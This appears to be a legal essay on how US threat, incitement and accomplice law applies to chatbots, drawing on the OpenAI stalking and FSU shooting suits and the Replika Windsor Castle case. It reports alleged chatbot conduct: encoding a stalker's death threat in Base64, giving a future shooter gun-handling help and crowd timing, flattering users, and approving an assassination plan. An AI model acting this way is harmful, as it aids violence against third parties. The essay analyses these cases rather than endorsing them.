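The Supreme Court answered the question eight years later in *Counterman v. Colorado*. From 2014 to 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a musician he had never met. She never replied and repeatedly blocked him, but he kept opening new accounts. Brusie's *The Mens Rea of True Threats* quotes messages ranging from the banal ("I am going to the store would you like anything?") to ones suggesting that he was watching her ("Was that you in the white Jeep?"). Others were hostile, such as "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you". Whalen stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. The trial court asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, and a Colorado jury convicted Counterman of stalking.

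Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court kept that test for deciding whether a statement is a threat, and added the requirement that the speaker be at least reckless. Kagan worried that people who have threatened nobody may stay silent because they fear misjudging how their words will sound, fear that a court will misjudge them, or cannot afford legal advice. Requiring proof of the speaker's mental state gives them some room for error. The majority accepted that some people who make real threats will go free because the state can't prove what they were thinking.

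The Court could have required more than recklessness, either purpose (the speaker wanted to cause fear) or knowledge (the speaker was practically certain of causing it). It requires a mental state of this kind for incitement because incitement is often "a hair's-breadth away from political 'advocacy'". Kagan thought that threats were usually further from political debate and that a reckless speaker has done something worse than make a mistake.

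Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Samuel Alito, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Kagan. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined in part by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed that recklessness was "amply sufficient" for someone who had repeatedly contacted a person against her will, and would have decided only that. Sotomayor considered recklessness too low a standard for threats in general, because a teenager could go to prison for sharing violent lyrics with another student, or an adult for a drunken joke.

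Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have required no particular mental state. She argued that a threat is no more valuable, and no less harmful, because its author failed to see how it would sound. She thought the test for a threat already protected people who were joking, because it covers few statements and assumes a reasonable listener who knows the full context. Thomas also wrote a short dissent attacking the libel decisions the majority relied on.

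None of the nine justices would have required more than recklessness for a campaign like Counterman's. Their disagreement about a higher standard concerned isolated remarks. The *Harvard Law Review* (2023) criticized the Court for treating a stalking case as a threats case at all, since a single misunderstood remark cannot amount to stalking. Brusie would also distinguish repeated messages from single ones, applying a reasonable-person test to repeated messages and requiring knowledge for single ones.

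The hardest practical problem with recklessness is deciding whose reaction the speaker should have foreseen. *Supreme Court Clarifies "True Threats" First Amendment Exception*, a post about the ruling on the legal blog Popehat, gives the example of Justin Carter, a young man whose trash talk on a gaming forum alarmed a woman in Canada. Other players might not have taken the same words seriously. It isn't clear whether someone like Carter must consider only the other players, or also any stranger who might come across the post.

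A developer can use the two parts of *Counterman* for different decisions. Barrett's approach suits refusals. If a reasonable recipient would take a requested message as a serious threat, the model should not write it, even if the user means no harm. The user's state of mind matters more for a ban, because a ban penalizes the user. Sotomayor's teenager should probably get a refusal or a warning, while someone who has ignored repeated requests to stop should lose the account.

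### Three situations behind one word

A content policy that forbids "threats" can cover at least three situations, and the law treats them differently.

Suppose a tenant asks a model to draft a note that will make the landlord too scared to visit. Nobody has threatened the landlord unless the tenant sends it. True-threat law covers the tenant who does, even though a model chose the words, because the tenant is the one communicating them. A developer has to act earlier than a court would, but the decision is much easier than with a speech that may or may not reach an angry crowd, because the request often reveals who will receive the note and what the tenant hopes to achieve. Some requests for threatening text involve nobody the user wants to frighten, as when a security trainer needs a sample letter or a landlord asks for a translation of a threat received in another language.

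A user may instead tell the model about a wish to hurt someone. The statement "I want to kill my landlord", typed to a chatbot, usually falls outside the doctrine because the user hasn't communicated it to the landlord. The Ninth Circuit's test depends on how "those to whom the maker communicates the statement" would understand it, and here the user has told only a program. The landlord isn't afraid. The violence may still happen, but that possibility doesn't make a private confession a threat.

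A statement can be a threat even if its target doesn't hear it directly. Watts was speaking to a discussion group, and in a case Rymer cited, a man threatened during a radio broadcast to assassinate Yasser Arafat. A user who expects the company's reviewers to read the conversation and warn the landlord may be using the chatbot to deliver a threat, unlike someone who treats it as a diary.

Justice William O. Douglas's concurrence in *Watts* gives a reason to keep confessions separate from threats. Douglas traced the law on threatening the President back to an English treason statute that made it a crime to "compass or imagine" the king's death. An innkeeper is said to have been hanged under it for telling his son he would make him "heir to the Crown", the name of his inn. Prosecutors in such cases were openly punishing thoughts. A reviewer who closes an account for "threats" because a user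 described a violent fantasy makes a milder version of the same mistake.

A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a conversation is safe because it contains no threat. Someone planning an attack has good reason not to warn the victim. True-threat law was designed to identify people who cause fear, and some of them would never hurt anyone. It is a poor guide to which users are dangerous, and so to which ones a company should report to the police.

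Finally, the model may produce menacing words to its user, such as "I know where you live, and you'll be sorry". The doctrine fits this situation badly. A speaker's inability to carry out a threat is not a defence, but a reasonable user who knows that a chatbot wrote the words may not expect an attack. A court applying *Counterman* would also have to find someone who recklessly disregarded the risk of causing fear, and it is unclear who that would be. Much frightening output would not be a threat even if a person wrote it. Rymer's example was "You have cancer and will die within six months", which terrifies the patient but expresses no intent to cause harm. Developers have good reasons to prevent menacing output, but harm to users is a better basis for the rule than threat law.

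### The stalking suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco in April 2026 involves versions of all three situations. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, alleges that ChatGPT fed her former partner's delusions and helped him harass her. According to the complaint, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, he was a 53-year-old entrepreneur who believed that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him.

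In Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), a request for an emergency order, Doe's lawyers allege the following sequence:

- In August 2025, OpenAI's safety systems flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company deactivated it. OpenAI upheld the decision on appeal, then reversed itself the next day and apologized for the inconvenience.
- On November 13, Doe reported him to OpenAI as her "ex-boyfriend and stalker". The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she saw no further action.
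- He left threatening voicemails, texted her "Who is going to kill you?" and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat in Base64, which he sent to her and her family.
- In January 2026, police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, among them assault with a deadly weapon and making a bomb threat. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but on April 8 it ordered his release because the state had delayed his transfer there.

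Base64 is a standard way to write data with letters, digits and a few symbols. It turns *rent* into *cmVudA==*, and anyone can turn it back with a free tool. If the allegation is true, the encoding would give the man little legal protection. Doe's family could decode the death threat, much as the doctors could understand a poster that never mentioned murder, and he would struggle to argue that he encoded it without realizing it was threatening.

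The allegation leaves open whether ChatGPT wrote the threat or only converted it. A developer's rule should cover both. If the user pasted the threat into the prompt, the model had the plain text, and converting it helped him deliver it. A rule against *composing* threats would not cover this, or requests to translate a threat or make it sound more official. Decoding is different because the person asking to decode such a message may well be its target.

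The other messages depend more on context. In one voicemail the man allegedly said he had "no fucking clue if someone nabbed you and put you 6 feet under". Taken alone, this refers to violence by somebody else, which Kozinski might not have considered a threat. But Rymer's opinion lists factors that another appeals court used, including how the recipient reacted, whether the speaker contacted the victim directly, whether he had made similar statements before, and whether there was reason to think him violent. On Doe's account, all of these point towards a threat. The finding that the man was incompetent to stand trial does not settle what he understood when he sent the messages, because it concerned his ability to take part in a trial.

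Most of the alleged campaign contained no threats. Doe says he used ChatGPT to generate dozens of fake psychological reports about her, with scoring tables and invented forms of citation, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. A developer that checked each report against the true-threat test would have found nothing to refuse. The harm came from the number of reports and who received them, so developers need a rule against harassment as well as one against threats. ChatGPT's alleged statement that helicopters were monitoring him was frightening, but it was not a threat either, because it described what other people were supposedly doing.

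In a November report to OpenAI, Doe identified the man and described what he was sending and how his target was reacting. That could have supplied context that a model lacks when it judges a single prompt. A company that receives such a report can compare it with the account's history, which here included an earlier ban. Conversation titles are weaker evidence. Doe's lawyers cite the titles "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" as signs of violent planning, but Eugene Volokh, who read the exhibits, guesses that the second refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses.

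Volokh doubts that most of Doe's claims will succeed. Courts rarely award damages for negligence that causes distress without physical injury, and they generally reject negligence claims over speech unless the speech falls within a First Amendment exception. True threats do, but the psychological reports probably don't. Volokh thinks Doe might have a better case for libel over the reports, but her complaint did not include a libel claim.

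### Can a court cut a user off?

Doe asked the court to order OpenAI to block the man's access, warn her if he tried to return, notify the police and any other targets, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI agreed to suspend his accounts. On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep them suspended until a hearing on May 6. The court would consider a longer injunction at that hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

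In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh objected to the procedure. OpenAI is free to close an account, but a court order to do so restricts the user's ability to obtain information and create speech. The man was not a party to the case and had no chance to defend that interest. OpenAI's lawyers raised the point for him, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 decision that struck down a ban on sex offenders' use of social media. Volokh's research assistant, who attended the hearing, reported that the judge did not discuss the man's rights. Volokh accepts that an emergency order may be justified, particularly after a court has found that someone committed a crime and is seriously unwell. He is less sure that a judge can impose one in a separate case without hearing from the user, and asks whether a court could cut off someone's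 Gmail account in the same way.

Kahn's order kept the man from using ChatGPT for any purpose. The order in the posters case was much narrower. It barred the activists from threatening particular doctors or publishing the posters with intent to threaten them, but they could still call abortion murder. It also came after a trial in which ACLA had defended itself.

Still, the order had a practical justification. It lasted about three weeks and required a suspension OpenAI had already agreed to, so it mainly stopped the company from changing its mind, as it allegedly had in August. A ban limited to messages to or about Doe would have interfered less with the man's speech, but OpenAI would have had to recognize those messages even when he left out her name, and he had allegedly already sent her family a death threat encoded in Base64.

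## Instructions and encouragement given to one person

Incitement law is mainly about crowds, and true-threat law is about victims who learn that someone means to hurt them. Many worries about chatbots involve neither. For example, a tenant might ask a model in private how to get into the landlord's house unseen, or whether the landlord deserves to die, and the model might answer. When a person gives such an answer, American courts turn to the law on solicitation and on aiding and abetting, which has no imminence requirement.

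### Encouraging a crime and helping with one

*Solicitation* means intentionally encouraging someone to commit a crime. *Aiding and abetting* means helping someone commit a crime, intending that it happen. The Supreme Court explained how the First Amendment treats both in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen had persuaded more than 450 noncitizens to pay for "adult adoptions" that he falsely said would make them US citizens. One of the charges against him was under a statute that prohibits encouraging noncitizens to enter or stay in the country illegally. Read literally, the statute might cover a man who begs his grandmother to stay after her visa expires.

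Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for seven justices, read the statute to cover only solicitation and aiding and abetting, and upheld it on that reading. She wrote that speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act has no social value, so the First Amendment does not protect it. Words alone can be enough for either offence, but the speaker must want a specific crime to happen. Solicitation is complete as soon as the speaker encourages the crime, while aiding and abetting requires somebody to carry it out. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented because she thought the majority had rewritten the statute to uphold it.

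A woman who urges her brother to shoot the landlord next spring can therefore be guilty of solicitation, even though spring is months away. *Brandenburg* might protect a speaker who told a public meeting that landlords ought to be shot next spring, roughly because that speaker is taking part in a political argument, however ugly, while the woman is arranging a murder.

*Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the Court decided five weeks before *Hansen*, concerns companies that serve everyone. A gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute on aiding terrorism, because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an aider must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong, and that a phone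 company does not aid drug deals merely because dealers use its phones. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so less of one requires more of the other. The platforms had given the Islamic State no special treatment, and the relatives did not claim that the gunman had used them to plan the attack.

A chatbot company, like Twitter, offers one service to the whole public. But its model writes a new answer to each user's question, whereas Twitter carried messages that the Islamic State had written. How much that difference matters depends on what the company knew, and the most important case about knowledge and instructions involves a book.

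### The murder manual

In March 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her quadriplegic eight-year-old son Trevor, and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Mildred's former husband had hired Perry, hoping to inherit the $2 million settlement Trevor had received for his injuries. Perry owned a copy of *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* and followed its instructions on killing and avoiding detection. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Hit Man Manual*, the book's pseudonymous author originally wrote it as a crime novel. Paladin Press published it as a manual in 1983 and sold about 13,000 copies.

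The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin relied entirely on the First Amendment and stipulated, or formally agreed, to the facts the families would otherwise have had to prove. It conceded that it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals, that it "intended and had knowledge" that they would use it to plan and commit murder for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. The trial judge still ruled for the publisher, reasoning that *Brandenburg* protected the book because it taught murder without inciting anyone to commit it.

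In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit disagreed with the trial judge. Judge Michael Luttig wrote that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy of lawbreaking, and that the trial judge had wrongly extended it to instructions for breaking the law. Imminence matters when a state punishes someone for trying to persuade. A helper is at fault for the help itself, which can be just as useful a year later, as with a book's instructions for building a silencer.

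Luttig relied on a line of earlier convictions. One defendant had sold instructions by mail for making the drug PCP. Others had coached audiences at anti-tax meetings in filing false returns. Many of those speakers sincerely believed that the income tax was unconstitutional, and courts protected their criticism of the tax but not their advice on what to put on the form. A model can likewise help a user argue that a law is unjust and, in the same answer, decline to explain how to get away with breaking it.

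*Hit Man* gave its readers encouragement as well as instructions. The Fourth Circuit noted that it addressed the reader as "you" and offered reassurance wherever a would-be killer might lose his nerve. In conversations with chatbots, practical help and encouragement can occur separately.

### How far the stipulations limit the precedent

Luttig accepted that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability when a publisher only knew, or could have foreseen, that somebody would misuse the information. Without that exception, anyone who published a chemistry textbook would have to worry about liability for any reader's misuse of it. Luttig did not have to define the exception, because Paladin had conceded that it wanted criminals to use the book.

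Paladin later argued that by "intended" it had meant only "knew". The court would not let it rewrite the stipulation, and added that a jury could find intent even without the stipulation. The book described itself as "an instruction book on murder" and promoted murder throughout. Paladin's catalogue marketed it to people who wanted to kill without getting caught, and the judges could think of no plausible lawful use for it. Luttig wrote that films and news reports that inspire copycats were different because their makers would presumably never intend to assist a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a set of teaching materials on the case, Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) ask about someone who shows a companion how to make a pipe bomb while clearing tree stumps from a field. If the companion later injures a person with one, the decision gives a court no reason to hold the teacher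 liable unless the teacher meant to help with that crime.

A second suit against Paladin arose after Robert Jones used *Hit Man* and other Paladin publications in a 1998 attempt to murder an Oregon woman, Bobby Joe Wilson. This time Paladin stipulated to nothing about its intent, but in *Wilson v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, Coffin (2001), a federal magistrate judge, still let Wilson's claims for aiding and abetting and conspiracy go ahead. Coffin adopted Luttig's reasons for inferring intent and added that Paladin had kept selling the book after learning about the Horn murders.

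Coffin dismissed Wilson's other two claims, that the book was a defective product and that Paladin had been negligent in publishing it. Those claims were based on the book's content, so the plaintiffs would have had to overcome the protection of *Brandenburg*, and their main evidence concerned Paladin's intent to help criminals, which the surviving claims already covered. Paladin's insurer settled both cases before a jury decided either, and Paladin stopped selling the book as part of the settlement with the Horn and Saunders families.

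The stipulations therefore limit *Rice* less than Paladin's supporters hoped. A plaintiff can prove intent from what a publisher prints and how it sells the work. The book's content limits *Rice* more, because few texts have so few innocent uses. The Supreme Court declined to review *Rice* and has never decided when the First Amendment protects instructions if the person giving them knows they might help a criminal but doesn't want them to.

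In his 2005 article *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, Eugene Volokh proposed protecting such speech in general, because most of it is also useful to honest people, with three exceptions. The first is telling a few people something while knowing that they are likely to use it in a crime. The second is the rare kind of information that has almost no lawful use. The third is information that could lead to harm on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it also has lawful uses. A developer can apply the second and third directly, since they depend on the text. The first is harder to apply because it depends on what the speaker knows. A chatbot answers one person, and the company may hold months of that person's conversations, but it is not obvious that anyone at the company *knows* what is in them.

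### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two men at the student union of Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. They were Robert Morales, who ran the campus dining service, and Tiru Chabba, an executive at a catering company. Five or six other people were wounded, depending on the account. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, with murder and attempted murder. Police obtained his ChatGPT logs, and Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026.

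Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) gives her lawyers' account of the logs, which no court has yet tested. They allege that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months about loneliness, rejection, suicide, Nazism and school shootings, as well as his homework and his hair. He uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns, and ChatGPT identified them and explained how to operate them. It answered questions about ammunition and how lethal certain wounds are. When he asked how many victims a school shooting needs to make national news, it gave an estimate. He also asked when the student union was busiest, and the shooting began within the hours ChatGPT gave. On the day of the shooting, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU and what would happen to the gunman, and ChatGPT described the likely news coverage and legal process.

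Joshi also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner by flattering him, accepting his view of himself as rational, and helping convince him that violence can be necessary to bring about change. But in the answers her lawyers quote, ChatGPT gives information and never urges him to hurt anyone. ChatGPT also suggested that he see a therapist, although it gave him a suicide hotline only twice in response to many questions about suicide.

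OpenAI replies that ChatGPT supplied facts available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation in April 2026. He said that under the state's aiding and abetting laws, ChatGPT "would be facing charges for murder" if it were a person (Ars Technica, *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting. OpenAI says bot "not responsible"*, 2026). The state has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in civil court. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, calls this the first such suit by an American state. The suit rests on consumer-protection law, so Florida does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*,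 2026).

Other victims have also sued, including Elizabeth Mall, a wounded bystander, in July and Reese Gourley, another survivor, in August, according to Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*. In September OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss one of the suits. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarizes the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In October a victim's widow responded that the First Amendment did not protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The motion still appeared to be pending in early December 2026.

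### Do the alleged facts fit?

Incitement and solicitation are the weakest theories. Both require somebody to urge a crime, and in the quoted exchanges ChatGPT only answered Ikner's questions. If a fuller record shows that ChatGPT praised a plan to attack the campus, solicitation would become more plausible, though a court would still have to find that somebody intended the encouragement.

Aiding and abetting fits the alleged help better, but it requires intent. Nobody would call a campus librarian a murderer for answering the same questions on different days, each from a different caller. But a friend who had heard all of it from Ikner, seen the photographs of the guns, and then told him when the building would be full would be in serious trouble, because a jury could infer that the friend understood the plan and meant to help. In his remark, Uthmeier assumes that ChatGPT was in the friend's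 position. But Florida's standard jury instructions require an aider to have a conscious intent that the crime take place, and Joshi's lawyers complain that the system never flagged the conversations for human review. If they are right, no employee knew about the plan, let alone wanted it to succeed. That allegation helps Joshi argue that OpenAI was careless, but it makes it harder for a prosecutor to show that OpenAI was an accomplice.

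Luttig's reasons for inferring intent from *Hit Man* do not help the plaintiffs much either. OpenAI markets a general assistant, forbids violent uses, and has hundreds of millions of customers who want it for other purposes. Almost every question Ikner allegedly asked also has innocent uses. New gun owners need to know how their guns work, and students want to know when they can avoid the lunch queue. Coffin's extra reason could matter more over time. Paladin looked worse after the Horn murders because it knew how its book had been used and kept selling it. OpenAI now knows what the logs contain, and if it left its system unchanged, it would find it harder to plead ignorance after another attack.

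*Taamneh* is a federal statutory case, so it does not control claims under Florida law, but its reasoning about ordinary services would help OpenAI. But the link to the crime is much closer here. The Islamic State's use of Twitter had no known connection with the Istanbul nightclub, whereas ChatGPT allegedly answered a question about the building where the shooting took place. Under *Taamneh*, courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, and the plaintiffs have fairly strong evidence of assistance but almost none of knowledge.

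OpenAI's point about public sources is no defence to aiding and abetting, since a getaway driver is guilty even if the robber could have taken a taxi. It matters more to causation, which plaintiffs have to show in a negligence case. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) claims that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. That will be hard to prove, because he already had access to guns and anyone can find out when a student union serves lunch. Joshi's lawyers say that Ikner first tried a shotgun, relying on ChatGPT's instructions, and that it failed to fire. The deaths came from a handgun, so the advice about the shotgun may not have contributed to them.

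### Suing over the product

The plaintiffs have mostly avoided the problem of intent by treating ChatGPT as a badly designed product. A manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design without intending harm. Mall's complaint criticizes the system's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and cites OpenAI's admission that one update to its GPT-4o model was "overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission is weaker evidence than it seems because OpenAI released that update on April 25, 2025, eight days after the shooting and too late to affect Ikner's conversations. Mall's point about memory is stronger. ChatGPT can carry details from one conversation into later ones, and Joshi's lawyers allege that days before the attack it recalled that Ikner had become a Christian. If it did, it could presumably have taken his guns into account too.

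Courts have disagreed about such claims. Coffin dismissed product liability and negligence claims against *Hit Man*, and Luttig doubted that a publisher should be liable for merely foreseeable misuse. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a 14-year-old's suicide, Judge Anne Conway of another federal court in Florida allowed both kinds of claims to proceed against the makers of a companion chatbot. Rinkerman points out that a ruling at that stage decides only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would support a claim. Conway's ruling also does not bind the judge in Tallahassee.

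Which line a court follows will probably depend on what the plaintiffs say was defective. If the defect is that ChatGPT told a user when a building is busy, the claim is about content and looks like the one Coffin dismissed. If the defect is that the system treated each question in isolation after months of warning signs, the claim is about how the product works, and a book has no equivalent feature. (OpenAI may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. Joshi's lawyers answer in advance that ChatGPT creates its own.)

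That second version of the claim is also the most useful for writing a content policy. For example, suppose a million people in a year ask a model when some campus building is busiest, and one of them is planning an attack there. Refusing the question would annoy 999,999 people to obstruct one. Suppose also that the attacker has uploaded photographs of guns and asked how many deaths make national news, and that one in 10,000 of the other users has done the same. About 100 innocent people then share the attacker's pattern, so a user who fits it has a 1 in 101 chance of being the attacker.

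The odds have gone from one in a million to about one in a hundred, though no single question has become more sinister. At one in a hundred, a developer can easily justify having the model withhold an answer about crowds and having a person review the conversation. Those odds are a much weaker reason to send police to someone's home, because 100 of the 101 people would be crime reporters, worried students or others with no plan. A developer can borrow the idea from aiding and abetting law that context turns harmless information into help with a crime.

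### Approval without information

In the English case *R v Chail* (2023), a chatbot gave encouragement and no practical help. On Christmas Day 2021 a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he had come to kill the Queen. He wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops shot hundreds of Indians. Earlier that month he had created a companion called Sarai on the app Replika, and they had exchanged thousands of messages, many of them sexual. When he told Sarai he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied that this was "very wise". It also told him he could succeed.

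Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, to making a threat to kill and to having an offensive weapon. Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him in October 2023 to nine years in custody, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. Only Chail was before the court, so the judge did not have to decide whether Replika's makers bore any responsibility.

A rule against dangerous information would not have blocked Sarai's replies, because Chail learned nothing from them about crossbows or castle walls. Yet they come closer to solicitation or abetting than any answer that Joshi's lawyers quote from ChatGPT. If a human friend had sent the same messages and meant them, English prosecutors could have considered a charge of encouraging an offence under the Serious Crime Act 2007. Under *Hansen*, an American friend who did so would have had no First Amendment defence, even though weeks passed between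 the messages and the crime.

It is hard to know how much the replies mattered. Before he created Sarai, Chail had tried to get military and police jobs that might bring him near the royal family, and Hilliard found that he had formed the wish to kill before he became psychotic. Sarai may have strengthened a decision he had already made. But Chail was a lonely, psychotic teenager, and his only confidant agreed with him. A human confidant might have talked him out of it.

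A developer can deal with this kind of encouragement more easily than with the questions about the student union, because no large group of innocent users needs a chatbot to approve a plan to kill a real person. The model can refuse to approve the plan and argue against it while still talking to the user, which is probably better than ending the conversation. Recognizing a plan is difficult because companion apps exist partly for role-play, and many game players introduce themselves as assassins, as Chail did to Sarai. But he also named a living woman and asked whether he could reach her at Windsor.

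## Whose speech generated text is, and who can intend it

A chatbot named Sarai told Jaswant Singh Chail that his plan to kill the Queen was "very wise". If a friend had said this, a court could have asked what the friend meant, but it cannot question or convict a chatbot. This matters in American law because both of the main tests for violent speech depend on the speaker's mental state. Incitement requires that the speaker intended the crime, and since *Counterman* a threat conviction requires that the speaker was at least reckless about how others would take the words. When a model writes the words, a court first has to decide who the speaker is.

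### Four possible speakers

The user is the obvious choice of speaker when the text is for somebody else. Sunstein compares a user who posts a libel written by ChatGPT to a journalist who reposts another journalist's libel. The journalist is liable if they knew the material was false or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and Sunstein would apply the same test to the user. This approach works for most threats too, but some cases are awkward. Suppose a tenant asks for a firm email about a deposit, the model ends it with "you'll be sorry when I come round", and the tenant sends it without reading it. The landlord is frightened, but the tenant was not reckless because they never noticed the risk. The user also can't be the speaker when the text is for the user alone, as Sarai's messages were.

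The developer could be considered the speaker because it trained the model and profits from it. It would then have a speaker's rights and could in principle be guilty as a speaker, but it rarely would be, because nobody at the company chose the particular sentence or, usually, even saw it. *Brandenburg* would therefore protect almost everything the model wrote, including calls to violence that could send a human author to prison.

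Many chatbots run on a model that another company made. The company offering the chatbot, the deployer, usually writes standing instructions for the model, such as a companion's name and personality. These can be good evidence of the deployer's intent. If they told a character to goad users into attacking their neighbours, they would be close to a confession. Responsibility can also extend beyond these two companies. At a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that a third company may have designed the chatbot's safety policies.

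The last possibility is that nobody is speaking. In 1983 a federal appeals court refused to hear a claim that the city of Augusta, Georgia, had infringed the free speech of Blackie the Talking Cat, who "cannot be considered a 'person'". The plaintiff in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* relied on Blackie's case and argued that output is not speech unless it reflects a human's intent to communicate, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. On this view, no speaker has the mental state that the incitement and threat tests require, so neither test can be met. Victims may still have a remedy in product liability, which does not depend on intent. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve such suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product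 Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

Sewell Setzer III was fourteen when he killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with chatbots on Character.AI, including one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbots produced.

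In May 2025 Conway let the company assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge an Oklahoma law against selling weak beer to young men. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. The company's lawyers had likened the chatbots to video game characters. The Supreme Court had held that the First Amendment protects video games because they communicate ideas, and Conway thought the lawyers had not explained why "words strung together" by a large language model did the same. She also relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 social media case. Barrett had asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice when it uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool determine which posts those are.

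*The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) points out that this left the company with standing to assert a right to receive output as speech, though the judge would not yet call that output speech. Conway did not rule that output is unprotected, and she could have reached a different view later in the case. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) backed an immediate appeal, but the parties settled in January 2026 before any appeals court reviewed the question. Conway's refusal is therefore one trial judge's preliminary view, which no other judge has to follow.

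### The argument over protection

People who think the First Amendment covers chatbot output mostly argue from the reader's rights. Aristotle has no constitutional rights, but Volokh notes that Americans have a protected interest in reading him. Dobson Santiago cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, a 1965 decision that struck down a law requiring people to ask for "communist political propaganda" from abroad before the post office would deliver it. Justice William Brennan observed in a concurrence that the addressees were asserting their own rights, so they did not have to show that the foreign governments sending the material had any. FIRE argues that Conway failed to appreciate what her decision meant for free speech, given how widely people use AI to communicate and find information. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits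 Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, warned that without First Amendment protection a government could restrict chatbots to output that recognizes only two genders.

Volokh compares developers to publishers because developers make choices about training data, adjustments to the model and safeguards. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it is not. Corbin Barthold of the trade group NetChoice later told the panel that even a model's sense of humour, or how hard it pushes back when a user is wrong, reflects an expressive decision.

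Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that neither the developer nor the user is speaking when an AI system generates text. Developers build systems like ChatGPT to produce almost anything, so most of the output concerns subjects they know nothing about, and some of it expresses opinions they would reject. Salib compares them to parents, who do not speak through their children. Users ask questions because they want something other than their own thoughts. Salib's main worry is safety legislation. If output were fully protected, a law to stop models helping with cyberattacks or new pandemic viruses would have to pass the strictest constitutional tests, possibly including *Brandenburg*. Salib would still give output some protection, because people listen to it and use it as a tool for their own speech, but governments would have more room to regulate it.

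The comparison with parents is weakest for violent content. A developer may have no view on most of the questions its users ask, but it has usually decided in some detail how the model should respond to a request for a threat or a bomb recipe. The model's refusal reflects a choice that people at the company made. A developer therefore has a stronger claim to be speaking through its content policy than through the ordinary answers that the policy does not cover.

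Volokh and Salib both accept that readers have a First Amendment interest in what a model tells them. Volokh would apply the ordinary rules for speech, while Salib would apply less protective ones because, in his view, the model itself has no rights.

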